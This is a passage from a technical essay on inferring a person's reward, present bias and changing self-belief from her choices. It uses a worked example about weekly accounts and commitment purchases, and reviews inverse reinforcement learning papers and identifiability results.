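5. Sum the results over the grid to get $c_t$, the probability under H of what she did this week given the weeks before. Divide by $c_t$ to get $f_t(j)$, and multiply w(H) by $c_t$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every episode, then rescale the weights w(H) so that they sum to 1. They are now the posterior over reward, β and α.
7. Smooth backwards. Set $g_T(i)=1$ and compute $g_t(i)=\sum_j T(i\to j\mid a_t,H)\,L_{t+1}(j)\,g_{t+1}(j)$ from the last episode to the first. The product $f_t(i)\,g_t(i)$, rescaled, is the probability that her self-belief was i in episode t, given the whole record.

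An observer who cares only about the reward can stop after step 6. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts Ng and Russell's two reasons for inferring rewards: to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward to act on. The posterior over R serves the second purpose. For the first, the path of the self-belief also matters in itself, and step 7 uses later weeks to correct earlier estimates of it.

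### Three weeks of the accounts

One hypothesis is that the benefit is 10, β is 0.5 and α is 2, with Tuesday's binding commitment priced at 1. The planner model then gives a purchase probability of 0.12 if she is naive (β̂ = 1) and 0.82 if she is aware (β̂ = 0.5), or roughly 0.1 and 0.8. We assume that after a failed week, a naive person becomes aware with probability 0.2 and an aware person becomes naive again with probability 0.05. After a week without a failure, the belief does not change. The observer starts with a probability of 0.1 that she is aware. She buys nothing and fails to do the accounts in the first two weeks, then buys the commitment in the third.

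The first week's decision not to buy lowers the probability of awareness, and her failure on Wednesday then raises it again:

$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.9}\approx0.024\qquad\qquad 0.024\times0.95+0.976\times0.2\approx0.218$$

The same two operations, repeated, give the rest of this table.

| Week | Probability of awareness before her decision | Does she buy? | After her decision | Given all three weeks |
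|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | No | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.22 | No | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.24 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The missed Wednesdays enter only through the transition rule, because her choice on the day does not depend on β̂.

The backward pass nearly triples the estimate for week 2, because a purchase in week 3 is more likely if she was already aware the week before. It slightly lowers the estimate for week 1, from 0.024 to 0.019, because if she had been aware that early, she would probably have stayed aware and bought in week 2. The observer can also compare whole paths. With probability 0.56, she became aware between the second and third weeks. With probability 0.15, she became aware a week earlier but did not buy until week 3. With probability 0.28, she never became aware and bought the commitment by a slip.

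An observer who used the same numbers but treated her type as fixed would, after three weeks, put the probability that she was aware at 0.04 and dismiss the purchase as noise. He would expect her to buy the following week with probability 0.13, whereas the observer who allows her belief to change would put it at 0.60.

With so few observations, though, the answer depends heavily on the assumed transition rule. If a failure makes a naive person aware with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, the final probability drops from 0.72 to 0.19. Two more purchases in a row would raise the 0.72 to 0.99 and the 0.19 to 0.94, so the two estimates get closer as the record grows. Estimates of when the change happened converge much more slowly, because later purchases provide little evidence about which of the early weeks she was naive in.

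### One filter for each reward

The calculation so far assumed a known reward. A second hypothesis is that the accounts are worth only 5 to her and she has no present bias. Missed Wednesdays cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, but under the second she has no use for a commitment, whatever she believes about herself, so she buys one with probability 0.02 in either state.

Two weeks without a purchase have probability 0.62 under the first hypothesis and 0.96 under the second. Starting from even odds, the observer therefore gives the first hypothesis, that she values the accounts at 10, a probability of 0.39. With the purchase in week 3, the probabilities of the full record are 0.168 and 0.019, and the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.90. For the observer who thinks her type is fixed, it rises only to 0.80, because his model fits the three weeks less well. The observer who lets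 her self-belief change is therefore more confident about the reward in this case, although he has more to infer.

He can't save work by running one filter with purchase probabilities averaged over the two rewards. Such a filter would treat the reward as newly drawn each week, so evidence about it could not accumulate. The transition rule can also depend on the reward. The Bayesian learner valued the accounts at 10 when her probability of having the higher β fell from 0.80 to 0.03 after five missed Wednesdays. If they are worth 5 to her, someone with either β would rarely do them, so she learns almost nothing about her β from the same five misses, and her probability falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. The observer sees the same behavior in both cases but has to attribute different beliefs to her.

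This also rules out estimating the path first and the reward afterwards. *MA-UITD* (2026), which recovers separate rewards for several interacting agents, works in that order. It estimates predictive beliefs from behavior, then infers the rewards given those beliefs, and leaves joint inference of the agents' internal beliefs to future work. For the woman with the accounts, the first stage has no single answer until someone specifies the reward.

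*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) handles the same dependence for people who are learning about their environment. The algorithm keeps a separate simulated learner for each candidate reward. After every demonstration, it scores each learner by how probable the demonstrated actions were for that learner, then updates the learner with the rewards it would have received. Because the updates are deterministic, each candidate reward has only one path, and no sum over belief states is needed. The same is true of the Bayesian self-learner above once her starting belief is given.

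Giles and Chan's experiments, all with simulated learners, show that a person who is still learning can reveal more than an expert. In the simplest experiment, one action brings an apple and another brings a banana, but with some probability the fruits are switched. When that probability is one half, the choice makes no difference, so an expert chooses at random and reveals nothing. A learner tends to repeat an action that has just brought her a fruit she likes and to switch after getting the other fruit, so her second choice reveals her preference. In a larger test, they constructed four rewards that lead an expert to behave identically. After 500 demonstrations by a learner with a high α, the observer had identified the true reward with near certainty, whereas he learned nothing from an expert.

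The learner is not always more informative than the expert. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, the learner could be more informative at α = 2, but the expert was more informative at α = 10.

In the same grid, an observer who assumed that a learner was an expert, or the reverse, gave the true reward a probability barely above his initial 4 percent, even after 181 demonstrations. Getting a detail of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. With a demonstrator in the middle of the range that Giles and Chan tested, most wrong settings still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent. For the woman with the accounts, this suggests that it is better to include some learning rule even if the observer doubts its details. The support for this is limited, because every wrong rule in that test came from the same family as the right one, and an observer who gives the true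 reward 20 percent still puts 80 percent on other rewards.

Errors from ignoring learning were largest in the earliest demonstrations and shrank as the learner approached expert behavior. Giles and Chan take this to justify the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. Rehearsal helps less when people are learning about their own self-control, because they may never become the planner that a standard observer assumes. A person in Ali's model can settle into committing herself when she doesn't need to, and a person who blames the task for her failures settles on a false view of its payoffs.

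### When the grid becomes too large

The exact calculation takes little compute for a problem the size of the accounts. Suppose the observer considers 25 rewards, 10 values of β, 5 of α and 20 of β̂. The recursion for $\hat V$, the value she expects from her later choices, does not involve her actual β, so he solves it 25 × 5 × 20 = 2,500 times and reuses each solution for every β. If the task changes from week to week, he has to solve it again for every version. The filter then needs about K² multiplications per episode for each combination of reward, β and α, where K is the number of β̂ values. For all 1,250 combinations and a year of weekly episodes, that makes 26 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in about a second or less.

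Several extensions make the cost grow quickly:

- A reward with five components and ten possible values for each gives 100,000 rewards in place of 25.
- If her self-belief is a distribution over five possible values of β, with probabilities in steps of 0.1, the grid has 1,001 points and the transition table about a million entries.
- If the reward and β can drift too, with 20 values each, the hidden state has 8,000 values and each episode involves 64 million possible transitions.
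- If she foresees her own learning, her belief becomes part of the planning problem, and the observer has to solve that problem for every belief she might come to hold.

Some large belief spaces don't need a large grid. If a Bayesian learner's only evidence is her own actions, then given those actions, her starting distribution determines the path of her belief, so the observer needs only a grid over starting distributions and no transition table. A random walk with small steps also reduces computation, because each grid value leads to only a few neighbors.

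When such shortcuts no longer work, particle filters usually replace them. The observer represents her possible beliefs by a few thousand random draws, called particles. Each week he moves every particle according to the transition rule, weights it by the probability of what she did given that belief, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. The amount of computation grows with the number of particles instead of the square of the number of grid points.

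A particle's β̂ will usually fall between the values for which he has solved the planning problem, and interpolating is risky where behavior changes abruptly, as it does around β̂ = 0.6 for the binding commitment. He needs extra grid points there or a fresh solution for each particle. Also, because the reward is fixed, redrawing particles can eliminate reward values but not introduce new ones. After a long record, nearly all particles may share one reward that happened to fit the early observations well. Running a separate particle filter for each reward avoids this, but requires a list of rewards short enough to go through.

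Another option is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior directly. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) does this for people who hold several beliefs that influence one another over time, which makes the exact posterior intractable. The network maps observations and actions to approximate probabilities for each belief. Training it requires much more data than one person's weekly accounts would provide.

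### What existing methods track

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier models of imperfect planners, including Evans and colleagues', hold a person's policy fixed over time. Two papers besides Giles and Chan's have tried to recover how a decision-maker's beliefs change, *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) and *Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022). Two newer papers have titles that sound relevant to self-control, *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). None of the five includes present bias or lets a self-belief vary.

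| Method | What is hidden | What makes it change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giles and Chan | The reward, with a learner's estimates for each candidate | Results of the learner's own actions | Simulated learners recovered more reward information in some settings |
| Hüyük and colleagues | The true reward and a path of beliefs about it | Rewards the observer never sees, or a random walk | Accurate paths for simulated clinicians; plausible ones for real liver allocations |
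| Chan and colleagues | A memory of past cases | Outcomes the observer does see | Better prediction of real liver-offer decisions |
| Rusu and colleagues | The reward | Nothing | Better fit in simulated grids and on a few museum visits |
| Kim and colleagues | The reward and the planning depth | The current situation | Better prediction of 99 players' moves than a standard reward-learning method |

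The method of Hüyük and colleagues is the closest in structure. Their decision-maker allocates donated livers without knowing how much each of eight features of the patient and organ matters. It acts on its current belief, receives a reward that the observer cannot see, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Standard inference for hidden Markov models fails here because the observer lacks the evidence that drives the updates. Hüyük and colleagues instead estimate the true reward and the decision-maker's initial belief by alternating between sampling the missing rewards given the current estimates and improving the estimates given the samples.

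The woman's self-belief is easier to infer as long as her only evidence about herself is what she did, since the observer sees that too. The seven steps above depend on this. If she also remembers how tempting each evening was, or knows she had a headache on the day she failed, the observer is missing part of her evidence and would need to sample it in the same way.

Hüyük and colleagues also have a version that drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that beliefs follow a random walk. They tested both versions on simulated clinicians choosing among real patients. For clinicians who never changed their beliefs or who learned by Bayes' rule, the Bayesian version had an average belief error of 0.12 to 0.14, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for a method that assumed constant beliefs. For a clinician who learned everything on a single date, the random-walk version did better, with an error of 0.15 against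 0.23. But the random-walk version recovers only the path of beliefs and doesn't estimate the true reward.

The least accurate approach was to split the record into periods and fit each one separately. With ten periods, the error was 0.39 to 0.42, worse than assuming that nothing changed. An observer who refitted a standard model every month to track the woman's changing self-belief would probably get similarly poor estimates, because each month would contain too few choices and the estimates would share no information.

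From real allocations in the United States from 1995 to 2020, the random-walk version inferred that two blood measures, INR and creatinine, gained weight in the 2000s. A scoring system that relies on them came into use in 2002, but the method was not given this information. A third component of the score, bilirubin, gained no weight until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues offer a clinical explanation for the delay, but they found it after seeing the result, and nobody recorded what clinicians believed at the time. Agreement with known events is therefore weaker support than the simulations, where the inferred beliefs could be compared with the true ones.

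Chan and colleagues make fewer assumptions about how people learn. They represent a transplant center's experience as a list of hidden numbers, called its memory. A neural network updates the memory after each case, using the patient, the decision and the outcome. A second network uses the memory to compute the perceived benefit of accepting an offered liver. A third network estimates the memory at a given date by reading the record backwards from the end, which serves the same purpose as step 7. The learned update can depart from Bayes' rule, for example by overreacting to bad outcomes. In the liver data, a bad outcome after a refusal made the next refusal less likely, and the shift was larger than after a good outcome.

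Their method separated accepted from refused offers slightly better than a deep network with a fixed policy did, scoring 0.824 against 0.803 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores measure how well the method predicts decisions, so the inferred beliefs could still be wrong. The method also assumes that clinicians are trying to maximize survival time, so it doesn't infer their reward. Chan and colleagues warn that it needs a lot of data and can't represent someone who tries an option just to learn from it. Both limits matter for self-control, because a weekly choice gives only about fifty data points a year, and a forward-looking Planner in Ali's model stays flexible partly to learn about herself.

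Rusu and colleagues use "hyperbolic" to refer to a curved geometry, not to hyperbolic discounting. In this geometry, they measure the distance between a situation's features and a set of learned parameters, and this distance determines the reward. The planner discounts exponentially, and no belief or preference changes over time. They tested the method on simulated grids and on 26 visitors' paths through a ceramics gallery, holding out four paths for the final test. It predicted those four paths best, using only 15 reward parameters, compared with 1,601 for a neural network. An observer with little data could use such a compact reward in the joint model, but the paper provides no way to infer the self-belief.

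Kim and colleagues let the planning depth vary with the situation. Their participants played two road games, one about crossing streets on foot and one about overtaking on a highway. For each of several depths, the method trains a policy that adds up reward over that many steps and estimates the rest. All the policies share the same reward, and the method mixes them according to the current situation. On new episodes of the crossing game, the mixture predicted 64.7 percent of participants' moves, compared with 54.9 percent for the standard method. A single fixed depth predicted 61.0 percent, and a mixture that stayed constant within each episode predicted only 61.7 percent, so most of the further gain came from switching among depths as the situation changed. Plain imitation, which infers no reward, did best at 68.9 percent. The highway game produced the same ranking.

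The varying depth determines how far ahead a player adds up rewards. It does not represent a changing self-belief, because the player holds no view about whether her later selves will follow the plan. The depth also depends only on what is on the road at that moment. A player who crashed in the last episode therefore has the same mixture of depths in the same situation as one who did not, so the model cannot represent learning from failure. Kim and colleagues report that the inferred depth correlates with anxiety and impulsivity, but the correlation with anxiety is no longer significant once they control for the score in the game.

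Their design does resemble the joint model in using a single reward for every version of the planner, so a change in planning cannot be mistaken for a change in what the person wants. The extensions of inverse reinforcement learning listed in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) include methods that instead let the reward vary over time.

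## When different kinds of change produce the same behaviour

The observer's filter returns a posterior for any record he gives it, but it cannot distinguish between hypotheses that assign the same probability to everything the woman might do. Such hypotheses exist even if nothing about her ever changes.

### What her choices leave out

Under the softmax rule, the ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the difference between the values of the two actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an observer therefore never learns the values themselves. Raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount leaves the planner's behaviour in that state unchanged. For planners who discount exponentially, behaviour therefore identifies the reward only up to a function of the state, known as a potential (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and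 IRL, Part II*, 2026). This ambiguity matters little, because two rewards that differ in this way also have the same best policy.

Skalse and Abate ask what happens under other kinds of discounting. Suppose the observer knows exactly how the person discounts, how large α is, and whether she is naive or sophisticated. Write Q(s, a) for the value she gives to action a in state s, worked out in the naive or the sophisticated way. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 6, for sophisticated planners, and Theorem 7, for naive ones, state that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when

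$$Q_2(s,a)=Q_1(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

for some potential Φ. They also prove that every potential has a matching second reward, which one can build by working backwards from the last step.

This resembles the exponential case, except that the two rewards can now have different best policies. On Wednesday, with β = 0.5, the woman values doing the accounts at −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 and leaving them at 0. Suppose instead that leaving them causes her worry worth −5 that same evening, and that doing them brings her nothing on Thursday. Doing them is then worth −6 and leaving them −5. The difference is −1 under both rewards, so at any given α she does the accounts equally often. Without present bias, though, doing them is better by 4 under the first reward and worse by 1 under the second. An observer who takes her long-run view as what she really wants should therefore encourage her to do the accounts under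 the first reward and leave her alone under the second.

The proof of Theorem 8 uses the same trick. If d(t) is the weight she gives to a delay of t steps, adding x to an immediate reward and x/d(t) to the competing reward t steps later doesn't change how she compares them, but it does change the comparison for anyone with a different weight for that delay. (Here x is −5 and d(1) is 0.5, so Thursday's payoff falls by 10.) By the theorem, if two discount functions differ at any delay short enough to matter, there is an environment in which, for every reward, another reward produces the same behaviour under the first discount function and different behaviour under the second.

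Theorem 9 covers every environment in which some action affects the chance of reaching some non-final state, provided that the two discount functions differ at a delay of one step, so the result is not limited to rare environments built for a proof. Present bias meets the condition on discounting whenever β is below 1. In the woman's week, buying the commitment is an action that affects which state she reaches. Suppose that buying it is 2 units more unpleasant on Tuesday than the fee alone, and that a Wednesday on which she is bound is 4 units more pleasant. At β = 0.5 the two changes cancel, and she behaves as before whatever her β̂. Without present bias, a bound week is now worth 5 instead of 3, while doing the accounts unbound is still worth 4, so the best plan changes from keeping the fee to paying it.

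More data cannot remove this ambiguity, because the theorems assume that the observer knows her behaviour perfectly. But they also allow any reward at each step, so an observer who knows that the fee is only money and that a bound Wednesday feels like any other can rule out the last example. The worry is harder to rule out, because people do feel it. Skalse and Abate's theorems also assume that the planner is either naive or sophisticated, with known discounting, so an observer who must also infer β and β̂ faces even more ambiguity.

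### Finishing at the last minute

Someone who keeps putting off a tax return until the deadline looks present-biased. In the working paper *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) ask whether an observer can draw that conclusion if he sees only when people finish a task. In their model, the net payoff from doing the task is drawn independently each day from the same distribution, which the person knows and the observer does not. She does the task on the first day when its payoff exceeds the value of waiting. The observer has ideal data, in that he knows the exact probability that she finishes on each day if she has not finished before.

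Heidhues and Strack prove that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever her β, β̂ and δ. Even a perfectly patient person grows more likely to finish, because she has fewer chances left of drawing an easier day. They also prove the converse for people who are either sophisticated or fully naive. For any β and any pattern in which the probability never falls, some distribution of payoffs reproduces the pattern exactly, though the naive case also requires δ below 1 and a penalty for missing the deadline. The observer therefore cannot learn anything about β from timing alone. Heidhues and Strack expect the same for partial naivete, but their proofs do not cover it.

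A two-evening example shows how an unknown payoff can hide β. A woman must finish her accounts by the second evening, and one evening in four is easy. An observer sees her finish on the first evening a quarter of the time. She may have no present bias, with the work costing her 4 on an easy evening and 8 on a hard one. Waiting then costs 7 on average, so she works on the first evening only if it is easy. Alternatively, her β may be 0.5 and the costs 2 and 8. Waiting then seems to cost half the average of 6.5, or 3.25, so she again works on the first evening only if it is easy.

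The difficulty persists when the observer assumes a standard family of distributions. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, people have ten days to pay a parking fine. A time-consistent person and a sophisticated one with a β of 0.7 draw their costs from different log-normal distributions, yet their chances of paying differ by less than one percentage point on any day. In another example, the person has no present bias and her payoffs follow a uniform distribution. An analyst who knows the mean and variance of the payoffs, but wrongly assumes a normal, logistic or extreme-value distribution, estimates a β between 0.56 and 0.82. The best-fitting of these models describes a naive person with a β of about 0.82.

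In this setting, a person's preferences about deadlines are also an unreliable guide to her beliefs about her self-control. Heidhues and Strack prove that, with payoffs of this kind, no quasi-hyperbolic discounter ever wants an earlier deadline, however accurately she predicts her own self-control. An observer who treated not wanting one as a sign of naivete would therefore misclassify every sophisticated person as naive.

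Their result concerns only timing data. They accept that paying to restrict one's own options reveals present bias within the quasi-hyperbolic model. Economists have also identified present bias from other choices by making assumptions about the reward, but the method in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) relies on sophistication and does not readily extend to partial naivete.

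### Separating what she wants from how she errs

All of this assumes that the observer knows what kind of planner he is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward into a policy. An observer who knows a person's policy completely must split it into a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann note that every reward is consistent with the policy, because for any reward there is a planner that turns it into that policy.

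Armstrong and Mindermann's simplest examples are absurd but fit the woman's behaviour perfectly. She may want exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other. She may want nothing and act as she does regardless. Or she may want the opposite of what she does and choose the worst action every time. An assistant that cannot rule any of these out has no safe policy. Using an earlier theorem, they show that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

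The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that it favours the wrong hypotheses. The program for each absurd pair is little longer than a description of the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person must be longer than the absurd ones, since it has to record how strong each bias is and where it applies, though this depends partly on how people judge rationality.

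A poker example in their appendix has the same structure as the woman's problem. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and judge his hand by the probabilities of the cards, or she may want him to win, to flatter him, and judge his hand by his confidence. These two rewards are exact opposites, but each explains her call when paired with a different belief about Bob's cards.

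Watching Alice on other occasions, such as when she knows what Bob holds, would normally settle the question. Similarly, an observer could estimate the woman's β from work for which he sets the pay, then use that value to interpret her accounts. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) goes further and learns the planner itself from data. The method assumes that the person has the same bias across many tasks, which the paper calls a very strong assumption, and the paper tests it only on simple simulated problems.

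Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another in this way, but reply that such judgements contain what they call normative assumptions, which no observation could supply. The observer who sets the pay assumes that she prefers more money to less and that she plans her paid work as she plans her accounts. They are right, but this matters less here than it might seem, because few people would dispute that she likes money, and a planner model with β between 0 and 1 and a positive α excludes the absurd pairs from the start. The second assumption is more doubtful, particularly over time, because if β can change, a value measured in March may be wrong by June. The remaining hypotheses can also differ a great deal while all being plausible.

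### Three unknowns and two choices

Heidhues and Strack hold the payoff distribution constant because, if it could change daily, any record would fit any preferences. An observer could simply assume that the payoff from doing the task is either 0 or −1, and that the chance of 0 on each day equals the observed chance of finishing that day. The woman's observer faces the same problem if he lets her reward drift.

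Each week she makes at most two yes-or-no choices, one on Tuesday and one on Wednesday, so a year contains at most 104 choices. If only her self-belief changes, the observer must infer 54 numbers: 52 values of β̂, one payoff and one β. If the payoff and β can also change every week, he must infer 156. Choice noise adds one more number in each case.

The choices are also less informative than the count suggests. Write b for the payoff, and keep the cost at 6 and the fee at 1. Without choice noise, a purchase tells the observer that two inequalities hold:

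$$\hat\beta\,b<6\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\,(b-6)>1$$

The first condition means that she expects to fail without the commitment, and the second means that the commitment is worth its fee. Many combinations of b, β and β̂ satisfy both.

Noise turns these yes-or-no answers into probabilities, which carry more information, but an observer who saw the same week repeated without limit would still learn only two probabilities, too few to determine the three unknowns (the payoff, β and β̂). Suppose α = 1 and she takes her own possible slips into account. With a payoff of 10, a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.55, she buys the commitment with probability 0.56 and, on an unbound Wednesday, does the accounts with probability 0.27. With a payoff of 11.1, a β of 0.45 and a β̂ of 0.525, both probabilities are unchanged. These are two points on a curve of combinations that all give the same two probabilities.

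Even an observer who knew β and β̂ would have trouble inferring a reward that could change arbitrarily. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that vary over time and notes that ambiguity can then arise at every step. It reduces the ambiguity with prior assumptions, such as that the reward changes only a few times.

### Three explanations for one purchase

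Suppose the woman skips the commitment in the first week and fails to do the accounts, then buys the commitment in the second week. In the first week, her payoff is 10, her β is 0.5 and her β̂ is 0.65, so she wrongly expects to do the accounts without the commitment.

Each of the following changes leads her to buy the commitment in the second week. The last column assumes that α = 1 and that she treats her own forecast as certain.

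| What changed | Payoff | β | β̂ | Advantage of buying | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first week) | 10 | 0.5 | 0.65 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Self-belief fell | 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Payoff fell | 9 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Self-control and self-belief fell | 10 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

If her self-belief fell, she has learned something about herself, and she buys the commitment because she now foresees the failure.

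If the payoff fell to 9, she has learned nothing about herself. She still overestimates her β by 0.15, but 0.65 × 9 is only 5.85, which is below the cost of 6, so she no longer expects to do the accounts unaided. The commitment is now worth 1.5 to her instead of 2, still more than the fee, so she starts paying for it just when the accounts have become less valuable to her. A woman who blamed the work for her first failure and wrongly lowered her estimate of its payoff to 9 would behave the same way.

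If both her self-control and her self-belief fell, her forecast is as pessimistic as in the first case, and she is right to expect less of herself. But her self-belief is 0.15 too high, as in the first week.

These numbers are only examples. With the payoff at 10 and β̂ at 0.55, any β above 0.25 fits the purchase, so her self-control could have improved from 0.5 to 0.55 instead. The payoff could also have changed in either direction. With β at 0.5 and β̂ at 0.65 throughout, a rise from 7 to 9 fits her behaviour just as well as a fall from 10 to 9. At 7 she expects to fail, but the commitment is not worth its fee.

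An observer who rules out some of these changes in advance will reach a definite answer only because of that assumption. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, describes the general problem that when a model leaves out part of a person's situation, the learned reward can include the effects of her beliefs and constraints.

### How much choice noise helps

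Without noise, all three explanations fit the two weeks exactly. With noise, their fits differ slightly, but the first week is the same in all three, so only the purchase can distinguish them. Suppose the observer knows that α is 1 and starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third. After the purchase, he gives 37 percent to the fall in self-belief, 31 percent to the fall in the payoff and 32 percent to the joint fall in self-control and self-belief. If she allows for her own slips, these probabilities barely change, to 37, 30 and 33 percent.

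Watching further weeks at the new values helps the observer tell the two changes apart, but slowly. If her self-belief fell and nothing changes afterwards, he needs about 92 weeks, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against a fall in the payoff. That calculation includes the occasional weeks when she does not buy. On those Wednesdays she does the accounts with probability 0.27 if her self-belief fell and 0.18 if the payoff fell. The calculation also assumes that he knows all the other numbers, including α.

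He usually won't know α. At α = 2, a fall in the payoff gives a purchase probability of 0.73, the same as a fall in self-belief gives at α = 1. A higher α also makes the first week more predictable, raising the probabilities of skipping the commitment and of failing from 0.73 to 0.88 each. This isn't evidence against a higher α here, because the two-week record contains no slips. All three explanations fit the record better as α rises, and the probability each gives it approaches 1.

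A long record from before the change would constrain α, since the observer could count how often she slipped. A fall in the payoff could then look like a fall in self-belief only if her choices also became more consistent. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes the related point that rescaling the reward doesn't change behaviour if the noise rescales to match. Doubling every utility and halving α, for example, doesn't change any choice, so the observer needs a fixed unit, such as the fee.

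If the cost of the work can change too, noise may not help at all in telling the explanations apart. Suppose that in the second week the cost drops from 6 to 5, β from 0.5 to 0.4 and β̂ from 0.65 to 0.45, while the payoff stays at 10. The commitment is then worth 2 before the fee, doing the accounts on the day is worth −1, and she forecasts that value as −0.5. A fall in β̂ to 0.55 alone gives the same three values, so the two explanations give the same probability to every choice on both days, at every α, whether or not she foresees her slips.

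### What an assistant would do with each explanation

Suppose an assistant has to plan the woman's evenings according to her long-run view. It can assume that her β and β̂ also apply to her other chores, some of which have the same cost of 6 and the same commitment for sale at 1. The explanation it chooses for her behaviour affects both how much value it assigns to the accounts and when it expects her to need help.

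| What changed | Long-run value of doing the accounts, before any fee | Payoffs at which she would decline a commitment and then fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-belief fell | 4 | 10.9 to 12 |
| Payoff fell | 3 | 9.2 to 12 |
| Self-control and self-belief fell | 4 | 10.9 to 15 |

If she could instead spend Wednesday evening on another task worth 3.5, and both tasks would need the same commitment, the assistant should schedule the accounts unless their payoff fell. The wrong choice would lower her payoff by 0.5.

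Mistakes about her planning can do more harm. Suppose she has a tax form with a payoff of 10. If her self-belief fell, she will buy a commitment without any advice. If instead the payoff of the accounts fell, she is still overconfident about the form, so she will turn the commitment down and leave the form undone, although completing it with the commitment would have been worth 3. For a chore with a payoff of 14, she needs no help unless her self-control fell. If it did, she will expect to manage, fail, and miss out on the 7 she would have gained with a commitment. An assistant that inferred her reward correctly but her β incorrectly would have no reason to offer one.

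Binding her whenever the assistant suspects present bias would risk taking control away from her and leaving her worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude, in general terms, that a machine that served an irrational person's preferences as well as it could would take control away from that person, though they add that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. The assistant could leave her worse off because, from the first week alone, it cannot distinguish a woman with a payoff of 10 and a β of 0.5 from one with a payoff of 5 and no present bias. After the fee, binding would make the first woman 3 a week better off and the second 2 a week worse off.

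## Data that separate changes in preference, self-control and self-belief

Three explanations fit the woman's first purchase about equally well: her self-belief fell, the payoff of her accounts fell, or her self-control and self-belief fell together. They predict different choices under other fees or payoffs, so an observer can distinguish between them by changing the fee or the payoff and asking her what she expects to do.

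### Two tests after the change

If we ignore choice noise for now, the most she would pay for the commitment in all three cases is β(b − 6), where b is the payoff, because she expects to fail without it. One test raises the commitment fee from 1 to 1.75. The other adds a bonus of 0.5 to the payoff to see whether she would then do the accounts without a commitment. She expects to do them if β̂ times the new payoff is more than the cost of 6.

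| What changed | Most she would pay | Buys at 1.75? | β̂ × payoff with the bonus | Expects to do the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-belief fell | 2 | Yes | 5.775 | No |
| Payoff fell | 1.5 | No | 6.175 | Yes |
| Self-control and self-belief fell | 1.6 | No | 5.775 | No |

Only the woman whose self-belief alone fell still buys, and only the woman whose payoff fell expects to work for the bonus, so the two answers together distinguish the three explanations. Her prediction about the original task would not distinguish them, because she expects to fail in every case (β̂ times the payoff is 5.5, 5.85 or 5.5).

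The exact numbers are not critical. Any fee between 1.6 and 2 would work, and so would any bonus between about 0.23 and 0.91.

These tests measure her present state, not how she reached it. If the payoff had risen from 7 to 9 instead of falling from 10 to 9, she would give the same answers. The observer could tell a rise from a fall if he had also asked about the bonus in the first week, when she would have said yes with a payoff of 10 and no with a payoff of 7. The tests also measure what she believes the payoff is, even if she has wrongly blamed the work for her failure.

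Changing the incentive can distinguish explanations that unlimited data on the original task could not. A drop in the cost to 5, in β to 0.4 and in β̂ to 0.45 gave the same choice probabilities as a drop in β̂ alone to 0.55. With a bonus of 1, the woman whose self-belief alone fell expects to do the accounts, since 0.55 × 11 is just over her cost of 6. The other woman doesn't expect to do them, since 0.45 × 11 is just under her cost of 5.

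Choice noise makes single answers much less informative. If α = 1 and she allows for her own slips, the commitment is worth less to her because she might do the accounts anyway. The most she would pay drops to 1.24, 0.81 and 1.00, so the observer would have to set the test fee at about 1.1. At that fee she buys with probability 0.54, 0.43 or 0.47, and the observer learns almost nothing from a single yes or no. Asking for amounts and probabilities works better.

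### What actions alone can show

Often the observer has only a record of what people did. Choices on the day do not depend on β̂, so he needs choices that depend on a forecast. Even then, as Fang and Wang (2010) explain in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, the record contains only the choices of a person's actual selves, not those of the future self she imagines, whose bias is β̂. The observer can use the recorded choices in place of the imagined ones if she is sophisticated, because the two then match, but he has to infer the imagined choices if she is partially naive.

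Economists try to infer how much weight people give the future by using exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some circumstance affects a person's future but not her immediate payoff. If two people face the same immediate payoffs but different futures, economists can infer this weight from differences in their choices. A bonus on the accounts satisfies the assumption by design, because it raises the later payoff without changing the effort required on Wednesday.

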